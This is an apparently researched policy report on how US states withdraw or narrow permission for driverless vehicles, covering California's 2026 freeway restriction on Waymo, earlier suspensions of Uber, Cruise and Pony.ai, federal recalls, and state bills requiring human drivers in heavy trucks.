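On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were weaving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, a maneuver called a traffic break. Video of the encounter spread widely.

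The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, six days after the Route 101 incident and 177 days after the incidents in May. It announced the order on November 17. Department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the hazard came from Waymo's vehicles repeatedly entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", according to the Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

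The DMV gave repetition as much weight as danger. Groveman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May. It is unclear who imposed those restrictions. The June briefing paper does not list Waymo among the companies the DMV had acted against, so Waymo may have adopted them voluntarily, or the DMV may have imposed them after the paper was written.

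Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The claim that they were isolated is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own recall report. The absence of injuries is a stronger defense, but the DMV did not need an injury to find an imminent hazard.

The order bars driverless operation and testing on all California freeways but does not restrict the rest of the service. Waymo told MyNewsLA that it still provides more than half a million passenger trips a week on surface streets (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It also continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

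To resume freeway service, Waymo must send the DMV evidence that it has fixed the problem. The department has given no timetable for its decision. Waymo had five days after receiving the order to request a hearing, but in its public statements it has mentioned only working with the DMV and other officials to resume service. As of December 5, 2026, the DMV had not announced any change, and the restriction remained in force.

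### How the cases compare

| | Uber (Arizona) | Cruise (California) | Waymo (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Test car killed a pedestrian | Robotaxi dragged a pedestrian | Repeated entries into freeway work zones |
| Days to order | 8 | 22 | 6 from the November incident; 177 from those in May |
| Grounds | Failure to put public safety first | Unsafe vehicles; misrepresented safety information | Imminent hazard to public safety |
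| Scope | All testing and operation in the state | Driverless testing and deployment | Driverless operation and testing on freeways |
| Company afterwards | Closed its Arizona program within about two months | Never regained its driverless permits | Still operates on surface streets |
| General rule | Survived; largely became statute in 2021 | Survived; the state tightened it in 2026 | Survived |

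The general permission survived every time, and other companies kept operating. Targeted withdrawal appeals to a state that wants the technology mainly because the regulator can respond to a frightening event within days without stopping companies that had nothing to do with it.

The drawback of a suspension is that it requires only the suspended company to fix its software. Smith told the senators he had assumed that every developer would respond to the Cruise crash by making its cars able to see or hear what was underneath them. Waymo cars later killed a cat and then a dog in circumstances that suggested to him that he was wrong.

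Candor clearly mattered a great deal in Cruise's case, though it is harder to judge whether it mattered as much as the crash. A human driver had caused the initial collision, the DMV acted after it learned what Cruise had left out, and it listed misrepresentation among its grounds. Smith's general argument helps explain why. He thinks a company's trustworthiness is the best available proxy for the safety of its driving system, because direct proof takes so long to gather. A permit system depends heavily on companies' own reports, and a regulator that catches one misleading report has reason to doubt the others.

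But a company can lose permission without hiding anything. Ducey suspended Uber over the crash itself, and Waymo's restriction is based on what its cars did. The DMV also found Cruise's vehicles unsafe, so it might have suspended the company even after a full disclosure, or it might have negotiated another fleet cut, as it had in August. The narrowness of the Waymo order does not prove that the state rewards honest companies, because the DMV had no power to order a partial restriction when it suspended Cruise in 2023.

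The severity of the harm does not explain the speed of the response either. The quickest order, against Waymo, followed an incident in which nobody was hurt. But Waymo had already received a warning in May, and by then the DMV had a penalty it could use without shutting down a service many people relied on. A regulator that can only stop a company completely may wait until something terrible happens. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority wrote to the CPUC about driverless cars that blocked traffic, some for hours, and the DMV did not suspend any company over it.

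None of the orders had legal force outside the state that issued it, yet all three companies stopped in other places too. Uber did so before Arizona acted. Cruise did so two days after California's order. Waymo had freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, and stopped them in all five. (Other reports put the number of areas at 15.)

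Companies have practical reasons for this. A company is likely to run much the same software everywhere, so a fault that one state finds probably exists in the others. Continuing elsewhere would also look bad to a jury if someone were then hurt. But the other states have no say over when Waymo's freeway rides resume there. Waymo must give the DMV evidence before returning to California's freeways, but it need not show that evidence to anyone before returning to Arizona's.

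### Recalls, the federal counterpart

The federal government's usual response to a dangerous car is a recall. When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must report this to NHTSA within five working days, tell the owners and fix the vehicles for free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. Unlike a state order, a recall applies in every state.

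A recall, however, applies to the vehicles and does not affect the company's permission to operate. NHTSA issues no operating permit for a robotaxi service, so it has none to suspend. It can warn owners not to drive a car until it is repaired, but the warning is not binding. A robotaxi company is often both the manufacturer and the owner of its cars, and the repair is a software update that it sends to its own fleet. It can finish quickly, sometimes before the public hears about the defect.

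In California's first case, state and federal regulators treated the same fault differently. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Tiny rounding errors had made the software wrongly conclude that it had lost track of its location, and the driving system shut itself off less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. NHTSA's recall covered three vehicles, and the agency accepted that Pony.ai had already corrected the code, so the cars did not have to leave the road permanently. Pony.ai could not test in California again until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver, according to the California State Assembly paper.

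In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software that had made one of its cars pull over with a pedestrian underneath. The recall dealt with the defect but did not restore the company's California permits.

Waymo's recall exposed the opposite weakness: cars may keep running while NHTSA questions whether a remedy was adequate and presses for a better one. Waymo reported the construction-zone defect in June, updated its software and returned to the freeways. About three months later its cars made the same kind of mistake there, and California stopped them within a week.

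California's DMV rules also tie state permits to federal defect reports and recalls. A company with a deployment permit must send the DMV a copy of any defect report on the day it files the report with NHTSA, and an open recall of the driving system is itself a ground for immediate suspension. That suspension can cover only the recalled vehicles.

For trucks, the federal government has a power closer to a state's. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration can order a trucking company out of service, which stops it from operating at all, not just from using a defective vehicle. When that happens, California's rules let the DMV suspend a driverless truck's permit immediately. No equivalent federal order exists for robotaxi companies. A 2025 Texas law requires them to hold a state authorization, but the requirement did not apply until May 28, 2026. Until then, a recall was the strongest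 measure a safety regulator could readily take against a robotaxi company there, and it would not have stopped the company from operating.

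## How legislatures tighten the rules for everyone, and how often they fail

A suspension stops only one company. To change the rule for every company, a legislature must pass a law or an agency must rewrite its regulations. States that had already allowed driverless vehicles have tried both. The best-documented attempts since 2023 are nine bills, two of which became law, and two sets of California rules, both of which were adopted. None of the four successful measures banned driverless vehicles, and every bill to require a human driver failed.

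### Eleven attempts

The table covers states that already had a statute allowing driverless vehicles and gives the number of years from that statute to the outcome. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill that a legislator introduces, so the sponsors' column lists both the groups and the legislators.

| Measure | Permissive rule | Driverless service begun? | Proposed change | Sponsors | Outcome | Years elapsed |
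|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) | 2012 statute, permits from the DMV | Robotaxis yes, heavy trucks no | Human driver in vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Aguiar-Curry (D), Teamsters | Governor vetoed it | 11 |
| California AB 2286 (2024) | Same | Same | Same | Aguiar-Curry (D), labor groups | Governor vetoed it | 12 |
| California AB 3061 (2024) | Same | Yes | More reporting of crashes and incidents | Haney (D) | Governor vetoed it | 12 |
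| California AB 1777 (2024) | Same | Yes | Duties after crashes and around first responders | Ting (D) | Governor signed it | 12 |
| Colorado HB 1122 (2025) | 2017 statute, task force approval | Shuttles and road-work vehicles yes, freight trucks no | Licensed driver in heavy commercial vehicles | Two Democrats and two Republicans, Teamsters | Governor vetoed it | 8 |
| Texas SB 2425 (2025) | 2017 statute, self-certification | Yes | State authorization | Nichols (R) | Died in the House | 8 |
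| Texas SB 2807 (2025) | Same | Yes | State authorization | Hagenbuch (R), through a House amendment | Became law; requirement applied from May 2026 | 8 |
| Alabama SB 222 (2026) | Statute allowing commercial vehicles | None reported | Human driver for oversized loads | Allen (R), state transportation department | Died | At least 3 |
| Colorado HB 1286 (2026) | 2017 statute, task force approval | Same as in 2025 | Licensed driver in heavy commercial vehicles until 2031 | Two Democrats and two Republicans | Governor vetoed it | 9 |
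| California DMV rules (April 2026) | 2012 statute, permits from the DMV | Robotaxis yes, heavy trucks no | Stricter oversight of operators, plus permits for heavy trucks | DMV | Adopted | 14 |
| California penalty rule (October 2026) | Same | Yes | Penalties for blocking first responders | State regulators | Adopted | 14 |

Seven of the nine bills passed both chambers, but governors vetoed five of those seven. In these states, the governor was more often the obstacle than the legislature.

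The five bills that would have required a person in the cab all failed. The other four dealt with authorization, reporting or conduct around emergencies. Two of those became law, and most of a third, Texas's SB 2425, became law through another bill.

A rollback, as defined here, comes after deployment, but the five human-driver bills came before it. No company was running driverless freight trucks in ordinary service in California or Colorado when the bills passed. Alabama's bill concerned oversized loads, which no company was reported to be hauling without a driver. These bills would have restricted what companies could do later. Among attempts to change the rules for vehicles already in service, two of the four bills became law, and both attempts by California's regulators succeeded.

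### Texas: from self-certification to authorization

In 2025, the Texas legislature took back part of the freedom it had given companies in its 2017 act. Under that act, companies decided for themselves whether their vehicles qualified, and no state office could suspend them. Senator Robert Nichols filed SB 2425 in March 2025, as robotaxi service was starting in Austin. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the main aims of the bill as filed were to require companies to give information to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) before operating and a plan for first responders to the Department of Public Safety, and to let both departments suspend or revoke a company's operations in certain circumstances.

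The Senate passed the bill in April, but it died on a House calendar that it reached on May 26, according to LegiScan's *TX SB2425* (2025). Two days later, by the dates in LegiPlex's *Texas Senate Bill SB2807* (2025), the House passed a different bill, SB 2807, that contained the driverless-vehicle rules. SB 2807 originally addressed whether a trucking carrier that requires its contractors to use safety equipment risks becoming their employer. An amendment on third reading, published by the Texas Legislature, added the rules for automated vehicles. The bill became law in June.

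The final act is milder than the bill Nichols filed. His would have required authorization for any vehicle operating without a human driver. The act requires it only for vehicles that carry passengers or goods commercially, as the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of the final version explains. An applicant submits:

- its contact details and a description of its vehicles
- a statement that the vehicles meet the legal requirements, including the ability to reach a safe stop if the driving system fails
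- a certification that the Department of Public Safety has its plan for first responders.

If the application is complete, TxDMV must approve it. The department does not judge whether the vehicles drive well, and the authorization never expires. Operating commercially without an authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

The procedure for withdrawing an authorization is slow. TxDMV can suspend a company immediately only over missing or outdated documents. If the problem is how the vehicles behave, the procedure has five steps:

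1. TxDMV determines that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public. Endangering the public means that the vehicle's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to.
2. It sends the company a notice with the evidence and a reasonable period to correct the problem.
3. If the company corrects the problem and certifies how, the case ends. If not, TxDMV issues a decision to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorization.
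4. The company has ten days to request a review, and TxDMV has ten days to complete it. The decision takes effect only when it becomes final.
5. The company may then ask for a hearing. If the state's hearings office does not hold one within 60 days of the final determination, the authorization returns automatically.

Under this procedure, Texas could not have acted against Waymo as California did in November 2026. Texas has no emergency procedure for dangerous driving, and TxDMV would have had to argue that driving into a closed work zone was likely to cause serious injury. Waymo could have replied with a software update and a certificate. Nichols's original bill expressly let TxDMV act if a certification proved inaccurate. The final act omits that wording but still requires the company to have corrected the fault, so the department could probably reach the same result by relying on that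 requirement.

Even so, Texas now has an office that can stop an unsafe company, which it lacked before. The act kept the ban on city regulation but removed the wording that barred state agencies from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. State agencies still may not discriminate against these vehicles relative to others.

The requirement did not apply until May 28, 2026, nearly a year after the law passed. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that in the months before then, a Waymo car in Houston tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane and another drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Texans can now file complaints about driverless vehicles on the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' website. According to its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the department can also restrict a company's operations while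 leaving its authorization in place, as California's DMV did with Waymo.

### Human drivers in heavy trucks

The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, made limits on driverless vehicles a national priority. In 2023, legislators in California, Illinois, Indiana, Nebraska, New Mexico and Texas introduced bills to require a driver aboard, according to Pluribus News' *Autonomous vehicle push hits speed bump in several states*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) warned the industry that it could lose ground in California and Texas, which had embraced the technology early.

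The California bill, AB 316, went furthest. It would have required a trained human operator in any autonomous vehicle weighing 10,000 pounds or more. The DMV already barred such vehicles from operating without a driver, but in January 2023 it had held a workshop on possible rules for them. The bill would have taken the decision on whether to allow heavy vehicles to run without a driver away from the department. Jason Rabinowitz, a Teamsters official in Northern California, told legislators the union did not want the DMV to make that decision.

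Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the bill's author, pointed to San Francisco, where driverless cars had blocked intersections and impeded emergency vehicles, and argued that trucks would be far more dangerous because of their size. She also said that driverless trucks could "decimate" the trucking workforce. Jeff Farrah, who led the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, replied that nobody had shown that a human operator would make the trucks safer, and that the bill amounted to a permanent ban with no route to approval. The industry also argued that driverless trucks would ease a driver shortage, which a trade group had put at 80,000 in 2021.

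Aguiar-Curry at first refused to add an expiry date to AB 316. The version that reached the governor would have required drivers for at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling it unnecessary because the 2012 statute already gave the DMV enough authority (California Governor's Office, *AB 316 Veto Message*, 2023).

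The legislature passed a nearly identical bill a year later, and Newsom vetoed that too. In the California Governor's Office's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he again promised to work with the bill's supporters on safety and jobs, and cited 35 other jurisdictions, including Arizona and Nevada, for comparison. He also vetoed AB 3061, the companion bill on reporting, according to Overdrive's *California governor again spikes driverless truck ban*. But he signed AB 1777, which created rules for when a driverless vehicle crashes or meets first responders, according to The Verge Today's *California governor signs veto autonomous vehicle law*.

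Colorado followed a similar course. Since 2017, companies have needed approval from a task force of transportation and public safety officials to test any autonomous vehicle in the state. The task force has approved driverless shuttles and the vehicles that follow road crews to shield them from traffic. HB 1122 would have overridden its judgment on heavy commercial vehicles by requiring a driver with a commercial license aboard to monitor the driving and intervene if necessary. The driver would have had to sit behind the wheel if the truck carried hazardous materials. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Motor Vehicle* (2025) lists a fine of $1,000 for a first offense and $2,000 for a second, doubling after that.

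The Colorado House passed the bill by 55 votes to 9 and the Senate by 27 to 8. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it in May 2025, writing that it "would risk undermining a process that is currently working", as Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* reported. He added that no other state had such a mandate. If he was right, none of the six bills from 2023 had led to one. Some states required a person aboard during tests, but they had never allowed driverless operation.

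Legislators tried again in 2026 with HB 1286. To avoid the governor, they drafted it as a question for the voters. Land Line's *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs* (2026) reported in April that the bill had missed a House deadline. Legislators revived it in May as an ordinary bill, and both chambers passed it within a week, by 59 to 4 and 27 to 8. As a concession by the sponsors, the requirement would have ended in September 2031 unless a later legislature renewed it, and the chief of the state patrol would have reported beforehand on whether to keep it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026).

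Polis vetoed the bill on May 28, arguing that it would make roads less safe by keeping out a technology that could improve them (The Colorado Sun, 2026). The bill's expiry date partly answered Farrah's 2023 complaint that a mandate would be permanent, but it didn't change the outcome.

The safety dispute is hard to settle with the available evidence. A person in the cab can take over when the software fails, and a trained driver can deal with a stopped truck or a police officer. But a person who only watches may stop paying attention, as Uber's operator did in Tempe in 2018. Representative Sheila Lieder, who sponsored both Colorado bills, pointed out that the truck maker PACCAR had chosen in 2025 to put people in the cabs of its test trucks. That shows a manufacturer's caution during testing, but it is weak evidence on whether the law should require the same of every company for years.

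Alabama's bill was the narrowest. It would have required a human driver only for oversized or overweight loads that need a special permit. The state's transportation department asked for the bill, but it still died. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) is the bill's placement on a calendar on April 1.

Similar bills have stalled in states that never passed a permissive statute. Delaware's SB 46, which borrowed from California's bill, left committee in May 2025 and needed a two-thirds vote (Delaware General Assembly, *Senate Bill 46*, 2025). The Reason Foundation, a think tank that opposed the bill, said in *Delaware Senate Bill 46 would not improve road safety* that Delaware would be the first state to enact a blanket statutory ban on driverless trucks. One Minnesota bill would have required a licensed operator in the driver's seat, and another would have blocked driverless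 trucks until an advisory board had studied them. Both were stuck in committee in April 2026.

A requirement for human drivers may be easier to add when a state first grants permission. In 2024 Kentucky's House revised its bill legalizing driverless vehicles to require a human driver in trucks over 62,000 pounds for the first two years, according to Land Line's *Rules on autonomous trucks a trending topic at statehouses*. Supporters had reason to accept the condition because they needed votes to pass the bill. Once a state has granted permission, companies have much less to gain from compromising.

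### Who asks, who opposes, and where bills stop

Unions initiated most of the human-driver bills. Colorado State Senator Larry Liston, a Republican, said the Teamsters had approached him and a Democratic colleague about running HB 1122 (The Sum & Substance, *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation*, 2025). A rail union also backed the bill because, its state legislative director said, driverless trucks would give the trucking industry an unfair advantage over railroads. In public, the unions cited both jobs and safety. The Teamsters (2025) urged Polis to side with Coloradans against billionaires who, the union said, wanted to automate their jobs and make roads more dangerous.

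The jobs argument wins votes, but it gives a governor a reason to doubt the safety argument. Liston, who said he was not against technology, called the bill "a reasonable idea". The bipartisan margins suggest that many legislators agreed for reasons that had little to do with unions.

Developers, technology associations and chambers of commerce opposed the bills. More than 40 companies and business organizations came out against AB 316. In Colorado, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote to Polis two days after the legislative session ended to ask for a veto. An industry lobbyist warned that companies could test elsewhere, the same argument that had helped produce the permissive laws.

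Some opposition to HB 1122 came from inside the state government. The Colorado State Patrol testified against the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB25-1122* (2025). Officials at the state's transportation department were enthusiastic about driverless vehicles and cited injury data from other states. An agency that already approves vehicles case by case has reason to resist a statute that would take away its discretion. A governor can then say, as Polis and Newsom did, that the existing process is enough.

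Police, fire departments and cities tend to ask instead for a phone line that somebody answers, a plan for moving a stuck car, or a penalty when a car blocks a fire engine. All four successful measures in the table deal with first responders. This pattern makes sense, because such duties cost a company far less than a driver in every truck, don't defeat the purpose of the product, and address incidents that officials have already seen. But with only four successes, it could be a coincidence.

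Bills fail at different stages. In Minnesota, they never left committee. In Texas, SB 2425 passed one chamber and ran out of time in the other. Many others probably lapse without a hearing. LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB5426* (2025) lists four related bills from the same session, including HB 4402 on human operators, in addition to the two in the table. The law Texas enacted that year states that no licensed human driver is required.

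A veto can also stand because the legislature has adjourned and cannot vote to override it. Both Colorado bills passed with more than the two-thirds majority needed for an override, but only in the last days of the session. Polis received HB 1286 on May 21, 2026, after the legislature had adjourned, and vetoed it a week later. Kentucky's legislature acted early enough in its 2024 session to override its governor's veto and allow driverless vehicles. A Colorado sponsor who wanted an override would have to get the bill passed weeks earlier.

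### California's rules of 2026

After Newsom vetoed the truck bills, the decision returned to the DMV. It released draft rules in April 2025, revised them, and adopted them a year later, giving heavy driverless trucks a way onto California's roads, as the Teamsters had feared. A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and complete a required number of miles before it can apply to deploy, as Heavy Duty Trucking explained when the rules were in draft.

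The same package tightened the rules for every company already operating. Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that the package lets police cite companies for traffic violations, requires companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and lets officials order vehicles to stay out of an emergency area. The package also included the partial restrictions that the DMV later used against Waymo.

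In August the DMV issued its first permits for testing heavy trucks to companies including Aurora and Kodiak. Kodiak's chief executive called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Teamsters California sued the DMV the same month (Jenkins, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). The union alleges that the department did not properly analyze the economic and human costs of driverless trucking (Eno Center for Transportation, *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*).

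That claim is about how the DMV made its decision, so a victory would probably send the department back to do more analysis and would not by itself establish that trucks need drivers. The truck permits and the stricter robotaxi rules belong to one package, so a court that set aside the whole package would also remove some of the state's newest powers over robotaxis. A court might avoid this by striking down only the truck provisions.

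California later tightened its rules for robotaxis. Over the Fourth of July weekend, several Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco and had to be towed, according to a photo caption in KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*. Waymo said their batteries had died. By early October, the state had a new rule that will penalize companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). Because 30 minutes is a long time during a fire, the threshold seems designed to punish companies that fail to respond at all. Cities that want vehicles cleared faster will still depend on the companies' cooperation and the DMV's other rules.

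The California Public Utilities Commission has opened another round of rulemaking on robotaxis, covering subjects such as children riding alone, according to the California Senate Transportation Committee. A 2026 bill would require the remote staff who assist driverless vehicles to work in the United States and hold a California license of the right class, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

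Unlike bills, agency rules don't face a governor's veto. But the DMV still answers to the governor, and its decision to allow heavy trucks matched the position Newsom had taken in his vetoes. The DMV also took more than three years to go from its workshop on heavy vehicles to final rules, while Texas went from a filed bill to a working authorization requirement in about 14 months.

### Places still deciding whether to allow driverless vehicles

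The unions that lost every fight over human drivers in the table have done much better where driverless service is not yet legal. In 2026, the Teamsters helped defeat bills to allow or expand it in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported that such legislation had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, by May. Missouri's bill had passed the House and would have barred cities from regulating the vehicles.

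These refusals to permit don't count as rollbacks, but they suggest why rollbacks are rare. A bill needs two chambers and a governor to pass, while a committee chair or a missed deadline can block it, so the side content with existing law has the easier task. That side was the industry in Texas and California and the unions in Maryland and Oregon. Party control doesn't neatly explain the difference, since Democrats dominate the legislatures of California, Colorado, Maryland and Oregon, and Republicans dominate Missouri's.

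A Teamsters spokesperson told Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) that the union would fight any bill that didn't require human operators and give communities the right to set their own rules. The early permissive states had mostly given up both the operator requirement and local control.

New York lets companies test self-driving vehicles only with a licensed operator inside, according to a 2023 table reproduced by Buckley and colleagues. The bill that stalled in 2026 would have allowed more than testing. Since New York has never allowed ordinary driverless service, it has no deployment to roll back.

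Boston is in a similar position. The same table lists Massachusetts as a testing state that requires an operator aboard. In 2025, members of Boston's city council proposed a city ordinance requiring a human operator. It would keep a person in the car within the city even if the state loosened its own rules, unless the state also preempted local ones.

**Illinois** is listed as a testing state in the 2023 table but as a state with no specific rules in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's 2026 list. Waymo began testing and mapping in Chicago in March 2026 with a person behind the wheel. Lawmakers may return to a proposed pilot program that would also study how driverless vehicles could fit into public transit (Malevska, 2026, *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated*). The Teamsters opposed the pilot.

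The District of Columbia, which requires autonomous vehicles to have a driver, has the most detailed proposal. Councilmember Charles Allen's bill would create a permit for commercial driverless service. A ten-hour hearing in July drew more than 80 witnesses. Industry representatives generally supported the bill but objected to its fleet cap and mileage tax. Allen sees an advantage in going second because the District can learn from cities that went first.

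Allen revised the bill in November. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes the main changes:

- Each operator could run at most 200 vehicles, and all operators together could run 800.
- The fee per mile fell from 15 cents to 7.5 cents, and the application fee from $1 million to $15,000.
- Rideshare drivers would gain the right to organize and bargain collectively.
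- An application would count as approved if the District's transportation department missed its own deadline.

The department could also order an operator to stop immediately if its vehicles posed an imminent threat to public safety. The District would have this power from the first day of service, whereas Texas went without it for eight years.

The cap may matter more. The earlier draft let the transportation department raise it by regulation, but the November version requires new legislation. Companies that wanted more than 800 vehicles would have to persuade the District's council, while opponents could wait. In Texas, the default was permissive, so people who wanted limits had to find the votes. But if the cars proved safer than human drivers, the District's cap would delay that benefit. Rogers, who writes for the Innovation Majority Institute, expects that paid service could not start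 before 2028 even if the council passed the bill in 2026.

Some cities are acting without a state framework. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reported that Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans were drafting ordinances in July 2026 for robotaxis already testing on their streets. A bill in New Jersey would require cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, which would in effect exclude Tesla's camera-only robotaxis. None of the eleven measures in the table took this approach of banning one design while leaving the technology legal.

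### How much weight the counts can bear

Eleven measures in four states is a small sample, and the measures are not independent. In both Colorado and California, the second bill repeated the first. Three of the four states had driverless vehicles of some kind in service, but only Texas and California had robotaxis carrying the public when the measures came up. Most of the country has therefore never had to decide whether to restrict a service that people use.

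The period is also short. Nevada passed its law in 2011, but large commercial fleets are only a few years old. Legislatures have not had to respond, for example, to a driverless truck killing several people. The nearest precedent is Arizona, which kept its general permission in force after the fatal Uber crash, but that crash involved a test car with a person at the wheel.

The table almost certainly understates how often restrictive bills fail. A bill that passes both chambers and is vetoed gets press coverage, while one that its sponsor withdraws before a vote may leave only a line in a database. Of the six bills in 2023, only California's attracted much attention. For the same reason, the table probably overstates the share of failures due to vetoes. The record for agency rules, two successes in two attempts, also overstates how often agencies succeed, because a regulator that drops a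 restriction before publishing a draft leaves little trace of it.

Two governors, Newsom and Polis, issued all five vetoes. Both are Democrats who generally favored the technology industry's position on driverless vehicles, and both leave office in January 2027. Polis vetoed a record 12 bills in 2026, after what Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) described as friction with a legislature led by his own party. The Colorado legislature has passed a human-driver requirement twice by large majorities. If it passes one a third time, a different governor will decide whether to sign it.

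## What makes permission easier or harder to withdraw: evidence from other technologies

Governments have had to decide whether to restrict other technologies already in use, and those cases offer some evidence about what makes a rollback succeed or fail. The best-known theory on the subject implies that rollback should usually be hard.

### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, argued that governments could easily change a technology's course while it is new, but nobody knows enough about its harms then to justify doing so. By the time the harms become clear, the technology is entrenched, meaning that people and businesses have arranged themselves around it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences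 are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that Collingridge himself criticized the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. One was to consider what he called the control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be a mistake. According to Genus and Stirling, he associated high control costs with long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and specialized infrastructure. Nuclear power has all of these. When nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, Collingridge advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because society loses less if it has to abandon it.

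Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over it. This gap is serious because the people a technology harms and the people who profit from it rarely have equal influence.

Controlling technologies has proved easier since 1980 than the theory predicted. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that regulation often lags behind a technology and then catches up, as it did with car exhaust. Advocates of control tend to lose the first dispute or two, then start to win as the harm grows and engineers find cheaper remedies. The article finds that this delayed regulation works best where the way a technology causes harm is already familiar, as with most pollutants. Control is harder where the risk depends on how people behave, or where the technology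 is a loosely defined capability with many uses.

### Defenders and accidents

A law that permits a technology creates people with a reason to defend the law. Political scientists call this policy feedback. When a legislature legalizes robotaxis, there are no riders, remote staff or investors to lobby for them. Five years later there may be thousands, and a legislator who wants to restrict the cars has to face them. The UCLA article describes much the same process, in which technologies in wide use have "accreted economic and political interests". It adds that the benefits of an innovation are usually concrete and immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and spread across the public. The beneficiaries are therefore easier to organize.

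Feedback can also protect a restriction if an organized group gains from the restriction. A visible accident can overcome the advantage of a technology's defenders for a while, because people see a specific victim instead of a statistical risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins trace the creation of the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 to fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft. They also link the creation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal licensing agency for reactors, to concern over reactor accidents in Idaho in 1961 and Michigan in 1966. But an accident does not always change the general rule, as Arizona's response to the fatal Uber crash showed.

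### Ride-hailing in Austin

Uber and Lyft began operating in Austin, Texas, in May 2014 without the city's approval, according to Courthouse News. That October the city council legalized them under a temporary ordinance (Austin Monitor, 2014). The ordinance imposed few restrictions, while taxi drivers had to pass a fingerprint background check.

In 2015 Austin police received at least seven reports of sexual assaults by ride-hailing drivers, according to The Texas Tribune's *After Sex Assault Reports, Uber, Lyft May Face Tougher Rules* (2015). In December the council voted 9 to 2 to require fingerprint checks for these drivers too, phased in over a year from February 2016 (The Texas Tribune, 2015). Uber and Lyft had warned that they would probably leave. They said the service depended on drivers who worked a few hours a week, and that these drivers would not bother to visit an office to be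 fingerprinted. The police chief, Art Acevedo, told the council he would like stricter checks but worried more about losing a way for people to get home late at night.

Selby (2016), in *Ellen Troxclair lacks facts for claim about chances of sex assault*, examined police data for the 15 months in which taxis and ride-hailing had both been legal. Police had recorded 23 allegations of assault tied to ride-hailing and six tied to taxis, but nobody could calculate a rate because the companies would not release the number of trips. A council member who opposed the fingerprint rule nevertheless told voters that taxi drivers were nine times more likely to assault them than ride-hailing drivers were. She had divided the number of allegations by the number of drivers or cab permits.

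The companies' supporters gathered enough signatures to force a referendum on a weaker ordinance, and Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on the campaign. On May 7, 2016, voters rejected the weaker ordinance by 48,673 to 38,539, according to The Texas Tribune (2016). Both companies stopped service in Austin the following Monday.

Leaving Austin cost Uber and Lyft little, because they had no cars or depots there to sell and could switch their apps back on later. They had already left San Antonio and later returned under a pilot program that made fingerprinting voluntary. Their threat to leave Austin was partly a bargaining position, since Uber had continued to operate in Houston under a fingerprint rule. A Houston official told Austin's council that his city had seen no evidence that the rule left Uber short of drivers.

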